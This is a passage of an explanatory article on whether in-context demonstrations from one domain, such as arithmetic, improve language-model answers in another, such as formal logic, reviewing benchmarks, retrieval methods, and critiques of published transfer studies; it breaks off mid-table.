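# Whether in-context learning transfers across domains, and what limits it

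## What it means for examples to transfer between domains

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to adapt to a task using material in its prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers set during training). For example, a user can type a few English words with their French translations, then a new English word, and the model will usually supply the French. Each translated pair is a demonstration, a worked example placed in the prompt before the user's question.

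Most studies of in-context learning use demonstrations from the same task as the question. A smaller number test whether demonstrations from another domain can help, for example whether worked problems in school arithmetic improve a model's answers in formal logic. The motive is mostly practical, since worked arithmetic problems are plentiful but worked examples in law or formal logic need an expert to write them.

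### Prompts, demonstrations and chains of thought

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. It distinguishes fine-tuning, which updates the model's weights using thousands of labelled examples or more, from few-shot prompting, which typically puts 10 to 100 demonstrations in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Zero-shot prompting gives the model an instruction and the question but no demonstrations.

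Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one it saw in training. Later usage is often less careful. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes in-context learning as learning to solve new problems from demonstrations, and *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, notes that practitioners often use the term that way. The ambiguity matters especially for transfer between domains, because an arithmetic demonstration contains no logic question. If it helps the model answer one, it must either convey something more general than the arithmetic task or elicit something the model could already do.

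A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Write $q$ for the question, $d_1,\dots,d_k$ for the demonstrations and $\theta$ for the weights. The answer $y$ then comes from

$$y \sim P_\theta(y \mid d_1,\dots,d_k,\,q).$$

Zero-shot prompting is the case $k=0$. The weights are the same with or without demonstrations, and only the text to the right of the bar changes. In the cross-domain case, the $d_i$ come from one domain and $q$ from another, but the model still receives a single run of text, and nothing in the formula marks where the domain changes. In *Language Models can Exploit Cross-Task In-context Learning for Data-Scarce Novel Tasks*, Chatterjee, Tanwar and colleagues (2024) marked the change with a short description of each task. When they removed the description of the demonstration's task, accuracy dropped by 11% on average for LLaMA-2 7B, a small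 open model from Meta, and by 8% for the 13B version.

For problems that take several steps, the demonstrations usually include a chain of thought, meaning reasoning steps written out before the final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built each demonstration as a triple of input, chain of thought and output, and the model then wrote out steps of its own. If $r$ is the reasoning the model writes, $a$ its final answer and $D$ the set of demonstrations, the probability splits in two:

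$$P_\theta(r,a \mid D,q) = P_\theta(r \mid D,q)\;P_\theta(a \mid r,D,q).$$

So demonstrations can change the model's reasoning or how it turns that reasoning into an answer. Wei and colleagues also tried demonstrations with the reasoning placed after the answer, and accuracy fell back to about the level of demonstrations without reasoning. The reasoning steps seem to help because the model writes them before it answers.

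Models can also produce those reasoning steps without demonstrations. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) got them by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt instead. Reasoning models, which developers train (usually by reinforcement learning) to produce long chains of thought, don't need even that phrase.

### Two baselines

The source domain is the domain the demonstrations come from, and the target domain is the domain of the question. The transfer gain is the accuracy on the target with source-domain demonstrations minus the zero-shot accuracy:

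$$\text{gain} = \text{Acc}_T(\text{source demonstrations}) - \text{Acc}_T(\text{no demonstrations}).$$

The gain is measured in percentage points. A gain below zero is negative transfer, meaning the demonstrations made the answers worse. Some papers instead report relative improvements, which can look much larger. Chatterjee and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 107% for LLaMA-2 7B, or about 20 points, and 3.2% for GPT-3.5, or about 2 points.

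Comparing borrowed demonstrations with zero-shot prompting shows whether they help at all. Measuring how much a user loses by borrowing them from another domain requires a second baseline, demonstrations from the target domain itself. A small experiment by Kojima and colleagues shows how much the results of these two comparisons can differ. They took demonstrations from CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and used them on two sets of math word problems: AQUA-RAT, where the answer is an option letter, and MultiArith, where it is a number. The model was OpenAI's text-davinci-002, and the figures are percentages correct.

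| Prompt | AQUA-RAT | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 22.4 | 17.7 |
| Demonstrations from CommonsenseQA | 31.9 | 27.0 |
| Zero-shot with "Let's think step by step" | 33.5 | 78.7 |
| Demonstrations from the target domain | 39.0 | 88.2 |

The transfer gains on the two targets are similar, at 9.5 and 9.3 points, but the borrowed demonstrations score 7 points below in-domain ones on AQUA-RAT and 61 points below on MultiArith. A five-word phrase (third row) also beat the borrowed demonstrations on both targets. Any prompt to reason in writing might therefore have produced the gain measured against a zero-shot baseline without that phrase.

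Newer work has addressed half of this problem. In *Towards Effective In-context Cross-domain Knowledge Transfer via Domain-invariant-neurons-based Retrieval*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) ask for step-by-step reasoning in their zero-shot prompts too. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, a companion study on six test sets. Neither study compares its results with in-domain demonstrations, so we still don't know how much performance is lost by using examples from another domain. Both teams also describe their work as the first of its kind, which seems to conflict with Kojima's table and with the 50 pairs of source and target tasks that Chatterjee and colleagues tested in 2024.

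The borrowed demonstrations appear to do better in those 50 pairs only because of one target task. With LLaMA-2 7B, accuracy over five target tasks averaged 18.4% zero-shot, 45.2% with one demonstration from the target task, and 48.3% with one demonstration from RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions. On one target, the sentiment of sentences from financial news, accuracy was 53.4% with the RACE demonstration and 33.3% with the target's own. Over the other four, the target's own demonstrations did slightly better, at about 48% to 47%.

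The zero-shot figure is also odd. The model scored under 5% on two of the targets, both four-option multiple-choice tests, where random guessing would score about 25%. Evidently it often failed to name an option at all, so some of the large transfer gain must come from fixing that.

The same experiments also show severe negative transfer. A demonstration of part-of-speech tagging (marking words as nouns, verbs and so on) lowered the model's score on the financial sentences from 34.1% to 1.4%. Chatterjee and colleagues report that models tend to answer the target task with labels from the source task. This label copying would explain a score so far below chance.

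### The test sets

Six test sets recur in this literature. The items below are new, written in the style of each.

| Test set | An item in its style | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | A library lends 14 books on Monday and twice as many on Tuesday. By Friday, readers have returned 30 of them. How many are still out? | 12 |
| PrOntoQA | Every brimp is a tolder. Tolders are snivs. Snivs are not blue. Each larn is blue. Ada is a brimp. True or false: Ada is blue. | False |
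| ProofWriter | Dana is cold. Dana is kind. Milo is rough. If someone is cold and kind then they are quiet. Quiet people are green. True, false or unknown: Milo is green. | Unknown |
| FOLIO | Every member of the rowing club can swim. Nobody who can swim fears the lake. Tomas either fears the lake or works there. Tomas is a member of the rowing club. True, false or uncertain: Tomas works at the lake. | True |
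| LogicalDeduction | Three jars stand in a row. The honey is left of the salt. The rice is right of the salt. Which jar is in the middle? (A) salt (B) rice (C) honey | A |
| AR-LSAT | F, G, H, J and K each give one talk, one per day, Monday to Friday. G speaks before H. J speaks on Wednesday. K does not speak the day before or after J. If F speaks on Tuesday, which must be true? (A) G speaks on Monday. (B) H speaks after J. (C) K speaks on Friday. (D) G speaks before F. (E) K speaks before H. | B |

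*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems written by people. Each problem takes two to eight steps to solve and comes with a solution in ordinary English. GSM8K is a convenient source domain because these solutions already provide the chains of thought.

In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, Saparov and He (2022) used a program to generate PrOntoQA, a set of reasoning problems. Each problem is built from repeated uses of one rule, modus ponens. For example, if all cats are carnivores and Fae is a cat, then Fae is a carnivore. Many problems use made-up words so that the model can't rely on stored knowledge, and extra sentences block shortcuts.

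*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) also uses templated English, but its rules can have several conditions. One of its two versions leaves open whatever the facts do not settle, so the answer about Milo is "unknown". The other counts anything unprovable as false, so the answer to the same item is "false".

*FOLIO* (Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2022) is closer to natural prose. People wrote its problems, which rest on first-order logic, the logic of "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not". LogicalDeduction consists of ordering puzzles, and AR-LSAT consists of analytical puzzles from the American law-school admission test.

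In most of these transfer experiments, the model only has to decide whether a statement follows, even when the task has "proof" in its name. The original ProofWriter task also required a proof, and Saparov and He graded the individual steps of the model's reasoning. Yan and colleagues prompt the model for brief reasoning but score accuracy by the last line, which is a letter or a number. Scoring only the answer may be acceptable, since Saparov and He found that the share of correct labels tracked the share of sound proofs fairly well when they allowed the model to skip steps, though poorly under their strictest standard. They tested only GPT-3 and related models, on one kind of logic.

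When tests are scored by the final answer, random guessing gets half of the true-or-false items right, about a third of the three-way items and almost none of GSM8K, so a five-point gain does not mean the same thing on each test.

### One prompt, three kinds of difference

Here is a complete cross-domain prompt, with one demonstration from arithmetic and a question in the style of FOLIO:

> Reason briefly in steps, then give the answer on its own line.
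>
> Question: A hall has 9 rows of 8 seats. Workers close 12 seats for repairs, and visitors fill half of the rest. How many seats do the visitors fill?
>
> Reasoning: The hall has 9 × 8 = 72 seats. With 12 closed, 72 − 12 = 60 are open. Half of 60 is 30.
>
> Answer: 30
>
> Question: Every courier at the firm has a badge. Everyone with a badge can open the north gate. Nobody who can open the north gate pays for parking. Iris is a courier at the firm. Is this statement true, false or uncertain: Iris pays for parking? (A) True (B) False (C) Uncertain
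>
> Reasoning:

The model continues from the last word. A good continuation goes from courier to badge to gate to free parking, and ends with B.

The demonstration and the question differ in subject matter (seats versus badges) and in answer format (a number versus an option letter). A model that answered "30" about Iris would be copying. But the two problems share a reasoning structure, the pattern in which steps depend on one another, whatever the subject. Both are chains of three steps in which each step needs the result of the one before.

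It is easy to change one of these without changing the others. If the arithmetic problem had three options, (A) 24, (B) 30 and (C) 36, the formats would match but the subjects would be just as different. A model could then answer the question about Iris correctly by repeating B, the demonstration's answer. If instead the badge opened the gate only when the alarm was off, and the alarm was on, the chain would break in the middle. The correct answer would become C, and the seats problem would no longer show the pattern the question needs. If the gate required a badge and a key, the solver would have to establish both and then combine them. Yan and colleagues illustrate three structures common to arithmetic and logic: chains, merging branches and blocked paths.

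Published experiments seldom separate these differences so cleanly. Moving from GSM8K to PrOntoQA changes both subject and format, and the structure may or may not match, depending on the item. Format can also vary within a single subject. Wei and colleagues used the same eight demonstrations for four sets of mathematical word problems but different ones for a fifth, because its questions were multiple choice. Much also depends on how the demonstrations are chosen. Many experiments use retrieval, which automatically selects demonstrations for each question by some measure of similarity, and a measure based on shared words may not find demonstrations with the same structure.

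In-context transfer differs from transfer through training, where a developer trains a model on one domain and tests it on another. Training changes the model's weights and so can affect every later answer, whereas a demonstration affects answers only while it is in the prompt.

Researchers have three main explanations for how demonstrations from one domain affect a model's answers in another. The first is that demonstrations carry reasoning structure. The seat demonstrations help with the Iris problem because they show a chain of dependent steps, and the model reuses that pattern. The second is that demonstrations set the format and prompt abilities the model already has, so the seat demonstrations show it how to lay out an answer and get it to reason in writing. The third is that demonstrations teach narrow procedures, so the seat demonstrations should help with other problems that need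 the same operations but do little for the Iris problem.

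## The view that examples carry reasoning structure

*GraphIC* (2024), a method for choosing demonstrations, compares the reasoning structures of problems using thought graphs, which show each step of a solution as a point with an arrow to every later step that needs its result. The hall seats problem and the Iris question have the same graph, three points in a row. On the view that examples carry reasoning structure, this similarity is why the solved seats problem could help with the Iris question.

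The view is most plausible when a model can do each step but fails to combine them. Yan and colleagues describe three such failures in zero-shot answers: the model skips a link in the middle of a chain, follows one branch of an argument and drops the other, or overlooks a condition that blocks the conclusion. A worked arithmetic problem might correct these mistakes even though it contains no formal logic, because the model writes its reasoning as a continuation of the prompt. After two solutions in which each line uses the result of the line before, the model is more likely to write a third that does the same.

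Some related work fits this view. Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners*, had models write their own relevant examples before answering, much as people recall a similar problem. This beat both zero-shot chain of thought and hand-written demonstrations on a range of math, coding and other reasoning tasks. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) tests the view more directly, though in training. Deleting, inserting or shuffling steps in the training examples reduced accuracy far more than changing the content within the steps. The order and dependence of steps therefore seem to matter a great deal when a model is trained on thousands of examples, but this result doesn't show whether they matter as much for two examples in a prompt.

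### Chains, merges and blocks

Liu and colleagues use the same three structures (chains, merging branches and blocked paths), which they call L-type, Y-type and block-type, and add a fourth type for everything else. Here is an example of each from arithmetic and from logic:

| Structure | In arithmetic | In logic |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each, sells half the rolls and bags the rest in fours. How many bags? | Every violinist reads music. Everyone who reads music can follow a score. Mara is a violinist. Can Mara follow a score? |
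| Merging branches | One van brings 5 crates of 8 lamps and another brings 3 crates of 6. How many lamps arrive? | Anyone who signs the form has insurance. Anyone who takes the class has training. People with both may row. Leo signed the form and took the class. May Leo row? |
| Blocking condition | A shop takes 10% off any order over $50, except for sale items. Nina buys a $60 coat in the sale. What does she pay? | The alarm rings when the door opens, unless the guard has switched it off. The guard switched it off, and then the door opened. Did the alarm ring? |
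| Other | Eleven coins, all worth 5 or 10 cents, come to 80 cents. How many are worth 10? | Four runners race. Ana finished before Bo. Cy was neither first nor last. Dee finished right after Ana. Who won? |

In the baker problem, 72 rolls leads to 36 and then to 9 bags, with each number depending on the last. The lamp problem requires calculating two separate products, 40 and 18, and then adding them. Nina pays the full $60 because the exception stops the discount. The race problem has no single path from the facts to the answer, so the solver has to try possible orders and rule them out to find that Ana won.

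Real problems often mix these types. A long deduction may run as a chain for three steps and then need two facts at once, and a single label for the whole problem doesn't show that change.

### The six-benchmark study

Liu and colleagues tested transfer among the six test sets described earlier. Five of them served as source domains, each with the other five sets as targets, which makes 25 directions. AR-LSAT, the law-school puzzles, served only as a target. The twelve models came from four open families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1) and ranged from 3 to 32 billion parameters. Each prompt gave an instruction, then the demonstrations, starting with the most similar, and then the question. The models decoded greedily, always outputting the most probable next token.

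The team compared three ways of choosing demonstrations for each question. BM25, a standard formula from search engines, scores an example $d$ by the words it shares with the question $q$:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\,\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\bar L}\right)}$$

Here $f(t,d)$ is the number of times the word $t$ occurs in $d$, and $\text{IDF}(t)$ gives rare words more weight. The ratio of the example's length $|d|$ to the average length $\bar L$ keeps long examples from scoring higher just because they contain more words, and $k_1$ and $b$ are constants.

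Embedding retrieval uses a separate small model to turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It then picks the examples whose vectors are closest in direction to the question's. A question about couriers could therefore retrieve a problem about delivery vans even if the two share no words.

Conditional-entropy reranking starts with a shortlist from a method such as embedding retrieval. It then measures how predictable the question becomes to the language model after each candidate group $c$ of examples:

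$$H_\theta(q\mid c)=H_\theta(q,c)-H_\theta(c).$$

$H_\theta(q,c)$ is the model's total surprisal (negative log-probability) for the examples followed by the question, and $H_\theta(c)$ is its surprisal for the examples alone. The prompt uses the group of examples with the smallest $H_\theta(q,c) - H_\theta(c)$.

None of these methods compares the steps of two solutions. BM25 selects demonstrations that share words with the question, embeddings select those with related meanings, and the entropy score selects those that make the question less surprising. Any match in reasoning structure is a by-product of these other similarities. The study therefore varies the retrieval method and not the structure, so any claim about structure has to come from examining the results afterwards.

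Its zero-shot baselines are also inconsistent. A zero-shot prompt contains no source examples, so a model's zero-shot score on a given target should be the same whatever the source. But Gemma3-27B's zero-shot accuracy on AR-LSAT works out to about 40% in four of the five directions and 34.8% when FOLIO is the source. With FOLIO examples chosen by BM25, the model scored 39.1%, which counts as a gain of 4.3 points but would be a small loss against the other baselines.

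### What the repair analysis counted

Liu and colleagues treat a question as repaired if Gemma3-27B answered it wrongly zero-shot but correctly with cross-domain demonstrations. Their evidence for structure comes from the repaired questions on one target, the ordering puzzles of LogicalDeduction. They had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, assign a structure type to each of these questions and each retrieved demonstration.

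For chain-type questions, they report repair ratios of 52.6% to 65.8% under embedding retrieval, depending on the source, and 18.4% to 26.3% under BM25. For questions of the "other" type, the ratios ranged from 5.3% to 36.8%. They conclude that the gains depend on whether the demonstrations match the question's structure.

The paper doesn't define "repair ratio", so it is unclear what these percentages measure. It could be the share of chain-type failures that the demonstrations fixed. It could also be the share of all repairs that involved chain-type questions, in which case a low figure for BM25 would mean only that BM25 mostly fixed other kinds of question. All six percentages match a whole number divided by 38 (25 of 38 is 65.8%, and 7 of 38 is 18.4%), so the sample may also be small.

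The two methods differ much less in accuracy than in how often they repair chains. On LogicalDeduction, embedding retrieval raised Gemma3-27B's accuracy by 8.3 to 12.3 points and BM25 raised it by 6.3 to 9.3. Across all the paired runs that the team tested for significance, the two methods had nearly the same accuracy, at 66.6% and 66.7%. If embedding retrieval does repair chains two or three times as often, BM25 must make up most of the difference in some other way, so repairing chains can't be the main source of the gains in general.

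Counting only repairs also leaves out half of what demonstrations do. Let $R$ be the number of answers that change from wrong to right, $B$ the number that change from right to wrong, and $N$ the number of questions. The transfer gain is then

$$\text{gain}=100\times\frac{R-B}{N}.$$

The reported LogicalDeduction scores are consistent with a test set of 300 questions. On a set that size, a gain of 10 points could come from 30 corrected answers and no new mistakes, or from 60 corrected answers and 30 new mistakes. Those new mistakes might also have followed demonstrations with a matching structure. Even when transfer in a given direction is severely negative, some answers will be corrected, and someone who looked only at those would find successes to explain.

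Structures can also match by chance. Liu and colleagues note that both retrieval methods return mostly chains. Suppose that 80% of retrieved demonstrations and 60% of the repaired questions are chains. Random pairing would then match a chain with a chain in 48% of cases, even if no structure transferred. A useful test would compare how often structures match for questions that the demonstrations repaired and for questions that stayed wrong. If the rates are equal, matching does not explain the repairs.

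The labels themselves add some error. *IsoSci* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) gives an idea of how much. The study used a panel of three language models, including DeepSeek-V3, to judge whether pairs of science problems had the same logical structure and met three other criteria. It measured the panel's agreement with two human experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The panel's agreement with the experts was 0.69 and 0.65, compared with 0.71 between the experts. So language models can make such judgments about as consistently as people do, at least as a panel. Liu and colleagues, however, used DeepSeek-V3 alone, and used it to sort single problems into types.

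They acknowledge part of this in their statement of limits, where they call their notion of repair heuristic and say it lacks a formally defined measure of structure. They also warn that the findings may not extend to other tasks or retrieval methods, and note that they used only one decoding setup. Yan and colleagues call their gains consistent but modest, and they too worked only with reasoning tasks.

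### The Legend of Zelda

Individual cases might be more convincing than percentages, since a reader can check the reasoning. Yan and colleagues print one in full. The question comes from FOLIO, the set of logic problems written by people, and its premises amount to this:

1. A Japanese company created *The Legend of Zelda*.
2. Japanese companies made every game on the Top 10 list.
3. Any game that sells over a million copies goes on the list.
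4. *The Legend of Zelda* sold over a million copies.

The model has to decide whether it is true that *The Legend of Zelda* is not on the list. Premises 3 and 4 imply in one step, without premises 1 and 2, that the game is on the list, so the statement is false.

In the zero-shot setting, the model first correctly inferred that the game should be on the list because it had sold over a million copies. It then treated the statement it was supposed to test as a given fact, found a contradiction, and concluded that the statement must be true. This mistake isn't a missing link, since the model had already made the only inference the problem needs, nor is it a dropped branch or an overlooked blocking condition.

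For the second attempt, a retrieval method based on the model's internal activations supplied a GSM8K problem about Scrabble. In the problem, there was one champion a year for 25 years, 60% of the champions were women, and 40% of the men had beards. In the solution, 40% of the champions, or 10, are men, and 4 of them have beards. With this example in the prompt, the model answered the Zelda question correctly.

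The new reasoning is worse than it looks, however. It gives three reasons why the game must be on the list:

- *The game sold over a million copies.* This is true, and together with premise 3 it would be enough. But the new answer never mentions premise 3, the rule that links sales to the list.
- *Japanese companies made every game on the list.* This is also true, but it describes games that are already on the list and gives no way of getting onto it.
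- *A Japanese company made this game.* This is true and just as irrelevant.

Combining the last two reasons is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. If every game on the list is Japanese and this game is Japanese, it doesn't follow that this game is on the list. A Japanese game that sold 500 copies would fit both statements and could easily be missing from the list. The zero-shot answer didn't rely on this inference, so the answer given after the demonstration reached a correct conclusion but used weaker logic in this respect.

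The Scrabble problem is not a good structural match either. Solving it takes a chain of three calculations, while the Zelda question requires applying one rule once and ignoring two premises. Seeing a problem that keeps the facts separate from the question may have helped the model, or its correct answer may have been due to chance. Yan and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6, which leaves some randomness in the choice of each word, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on another.

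A second printed case, also from FOLIO, has a similar weakness. It concerns Bonnie, a member of a school club, and the retrieved demonstration is a problem about the percentage of students present in school. In its new answer, the model says that the rule that people who chaperone dances are not students at the school contradicts the rule that Bonnie is a student there if she is very engaged. These rules conflict only if Bonnie both chaperones dances and is very engaged, which the premises don't establish. The model then rejects as contradictory the claim that Bonnie chaperones dances or often performs in talent shows, although this claim follows from the premises.

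The best published example supporting the structure view comes from Liu and colleagues, who used demonstrations from PrOntoQA and a question from ProofWriter. The question is whether Erin is quiet, and the correct reasoning is a long chain: Erin is blue, so she is nice, so she is cold, so she is big, so she is quiet. Zero-shot, the model got as far as "nice" and answered that nothing connected Erin with being quiet. After two PrOntoQA problems solved by long chains, it completed the chain and answered correctly, which is the kind of change the structure view predicts.

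Even here, the model took one unsound step: it wrote that Erin must be cold because blue and cold often go together, although the problem includes a rule that all nice things are cold. PrOntoQA and ProofWriter are also both templated logic, so they are much closer to each other than either is to arithmetic. The appendix prints the wrong problem above these answers, one that asks whether someone called Gary is red.

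### Matched and mismatched examples

What the view needs is a comparison between demonstrations that share the question's structure and demonstrations that don't:

$$\text{structure effect}=\text{Acc}_T(\text{matched})-\text{Acc}_T(\text{mismatched}).$$

A test of this view should compare demonstrations that match the target task's reasoning structure with demonstrations that don't. The two sets should be alike in subject, answer format, length and correctness. A gain over zero-shot prompting is not enough, because mismatched demonstrations might produce the same gain.

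Yan and colleagues come closest to it in a cross-domain setting. They compared their retrieval method, which uses selected neurons in the model, with the same method using randomly chosen neurons. The demonstrations came from GSM8K and the questions from FOLIO. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, and the zero-shot figures come from their main comparison.

| Model | Zero-shot | Random neurons | Selected neurons |
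|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3 | 60.3 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.8 | 59.5 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 67.4 | 68.8 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.7 | 84.0 | 85.5 |

Random neurons gave more than half of the gain on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and a little under half on Qwen2.5 14B, but did worse than zero-shot prompting on Qwen2.5 7B. The selected neurons beat the random ones on every model, by 1.5 to 3.3 points, so the choice of arithmetic problem seems to matter somewhat. But nobody checked whether the better-performing examples had better-matched structures. Random neurons still respond to the content of a text, so the middle column is not a test of randomly chosen examples.

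Other experiments have used clearly irrelevant examples. In *Relevant or Random*, Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 generate its own examples, as Yasunaga and colleagues had done, but in some prompts they asked for random ones. On a five-object version of LogicalDeduction, accuracy was 51.2% with relevant examples and 49.5% with random biology questions. On GSM8K, the biology questions led to higher accuracy than relevant examples, 75.3% compared with 71.5%.

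Errors in the examples confound this apparent evidence against theories based on analogy. Qin and colleagues checked 50 model-written examples of each kind for MATH, a set of harder math problems, and found that only 62% of the relevant ones had correct answers, compared with 86% of the random math problems. When they replaced the answers with ones from GPT-4, a stronger model, the relevant examples led 44.4% to 40.0% on MATH, while the difference almost vanished on GSM8K. Relevance can evidently help once the examples are correct, at least on harder problems. But "relevant" here meant similar in topic, so this still doesn't isolate the effect of structure.

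*Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) describes an experiment that shuffled how questions, reasoning and answers were matched across examples. Performance fell but stayed higher than with no examples, so a model can benefit from reasoning that belongs to another question. Irrelevant or inaccurate steps within the reasoning did more damage than the shuffling. This is easier to reconcile with the structure view, because shuffling whole solutions leaves the steps inside each one in order.

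A demonstration can also show the right pattern without the model using it. In one failure described in *From Harm to Help* (2025), the demonstration and the question both mentioned the digits 1 to 8. The model copied the demonstration's idea of splitting the digits into two groups with sums near 18, although the question called for something else. In another, the demonstration turned an abstract rule into an explicit list of forbidden pairs. This method would have helped with the new question, but the model didn't apply it.

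*In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) reports a more systematic test, in which each prompt had ten worked examples from the same science as the question, but for tasks that needed other formulas. Every example followed the same routine of stating a formula, extracting the values and doing the arithmetic, yet accuracy stayed below the zero-shot level. When the examples used the formula the question needed, accuracy was about 99%. In these tasks, then, the general pattern of the solution helped little without the specific procedure.

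Better tools for this test already exist. *GraphIC* retrieves examples by the similarity of their thought graphs, and *Reasoning Graph Enhanced Exemplars Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2024) reranks them in a similar way. The second method uses one similarity measure for math, where the graph's nodes have detailed labels, and a simpler one for logic, where they don't. Searching across arithmetic and logic would need a single measure that works for both.

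The problem pairs of Abdaljalil and colleagues may be even more useful. Each of the 144 pairs joins two problems from different sciences that need different knowledge but the same sequence of steps. For example, one asks for the pressure of a gas and the other for the acidity of a solution, and both require the solver to recall a formula, substitute the values and compute. The researchers ran all the problems zero-shot to test whether switching on a model's reasoning mode, or using a model trained to reason, helped with both problems in a pair. In 63 of the 69 pairs with any gain, only one problem improved, which seems to suggest that improvements don't follow structure. The method exaggerates this effect, because if the standard model had already solved one problem of a pair, only the other could improve.

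The same pairs would allow a fairly clean test of demonstrations. A researcher could precede the acidity question with either the solved gas problem or another solved physics problem of equal length but different structure, such as a chain of unit conversions. Both demonstrations would come from physics and could have the same answer format, so if the gas problem consistently helped more, that would be evidence that structure transfers.

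## The view that examples set the format and prompt existing abilities

Kojima and colleagues concluded from their cross-domain results that models use demonstrations mostly to infer the repeated format, not the task itself. Demonstrations from CommonsenseQA had brought almost equal gains in points on AQUA-RAT and MultiArith. On AQUA-RAT, which shares CommonsenseQA's multiple-choice format, that was 57% of the gain from target-domain demonstrations. On MultiArith, which doesn't share the format, it was only 13%.

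Two targets and one model are weak evidence for that, particularly as the gap on AQUA-RAT was already small. But the idea is plausible, because a model that can solve a problem may still fail the test if it answers without working the problem out or gives its answer in a form that the scoring program rejects. A demonstration from almost any domain could fix both faults. On this view, demonstrations from other domains help only by showing the model how to answer.

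The wording of the request for a final answer can greatly change a model's score. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts, Kojima's team measured zero-shot accuracy of 12.7% with a request tailored to the answer format and 54.3% with just "The answer is". On a coin-flipping puzzle, accuracy was 12.8% with the tailored request and 53.8% with the simpler one. Guessing would score about 50% on either test, so the model presumably often gave no usable answer to the tailored request.

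The model's accuracy on MultiArith was much higher when the prompt asked for reasoning. It scored 78.7% after "Let's think step by step" and 74.5% after "Let's think about this logically", but 18.8% after "Don't think. Just feel." and 13.1% after "It's a beautiful day." None of these phrases explains how to do arithmetic, so the model could already do most of the problems.

The result with CommonsenseQA demonstrations fits this view less well. These demonstrations also contain written reasoning, yet they brought MultiArith accuracy only to 27.0%, so getting the model to write some kind of reasoning was evidently not enough. Perhaps they elicited the wrong style, such as the short verbal justifications that suit questions about everyday life.

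### Random labels

If demonstrations mainly set the format, it shouldn't matter much whether their labels are correct. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this on 26 datasets with six models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters. They gave each model 16 demonstrations and replaced every label with a random one from the allowed set, so that a positive film review might carry the label "negative". Scores fell by 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. In most cases, the models still did much better with randomly labelled demonstrations than with none.

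The team then changed other parts of the demonstrations, keeping the random labels, to see what did matter:

| Further change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Sentences from an unrelated corpus replace the inputs | Falls by 3 to 16 points for most models |
| Random English words replace the labels | Falls by 5 to 16 points when the model predicts labels directly |
| Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | Close to having no demonstrations, or worse |

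The first row is closest to a cross-domain prompt because it pairs text from outside the target task with the task's own labels. With these pairs, MetaICL, a small model given extra training in using demonstrations, kept 95% of the usual benefit on classification and 82% on multiple choice. But GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model without that training, did worse on multiple choice than it did with no demonstrations. Most cross-domain prompts change both the text and the labels, and both mattered in these tests.

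*Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (2024) divides the benefit of demonstrations into three parts: keeping answers within the allowed set of labels, expressing them in the expected form, and choosing the right label more often. The first two were positive for every model and task tested and made up much of the total benefit, while the third was unstable.

Later work has weakened the claim that labels hardly matter. Min and colleagues themselves noted exceptions to their average results. The largest was a loss of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on Financial-Phrasebank, the set of financial news sentences that Chatterjee and colleagues later used as a target. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) distinguishes task recognition, where the model identifies a familiar task from how the inputs and labels look, from task learning, where it picks up a new mapping from the pairs. Random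 labels prevent task learning but leave task recognition intact.

Flipped labels are a harder test of this view. If every hateful post is labeled "non-hate" and answers are scored against the flipped labels, a model that took only the format from its demonstrations would keep giving the ordinary labels and be marked wrong. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, some with little more than a billion parameters, learned flipped labels on tasks about understanding a given text. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning: Why Small LLMs Cannot Flip Their Labels* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, but its prompts also contained an instruction to classify reviews as positive or negative. That instruction contradicted the flipped demonstrations and may explain part of the difference. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026)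 describes the evidence as still mixed: random labels sometimes do little harm, but models can also learn new mappings and lose accuracy when the pairs are corrupted.

### Invalid and irrelevant reasoning

A chain of thought might teach a model more than a short label does. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) rewrote the reasoning in their demonstrations so that it no longer made sense. One problem asks how many chocolates two sisters have left if they start with 32 and 42 and eat 35. The valid solution adds 32 and 42 and subtracts 35. The invalid one starts with the 10 more chocolates that one sister had, adds 35, and subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach the correct answer, 39.

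The table shows two models' accuracy on GSM8K. Text-davinci-002, the model Kojima used, was tested on 800 of the questions. Flan-PaLM is a Google model whose training had included arithmetic with chains of thought.

| Demonstrations | text-davinci-002 | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without reasoning | 15.4 | 21.8 |
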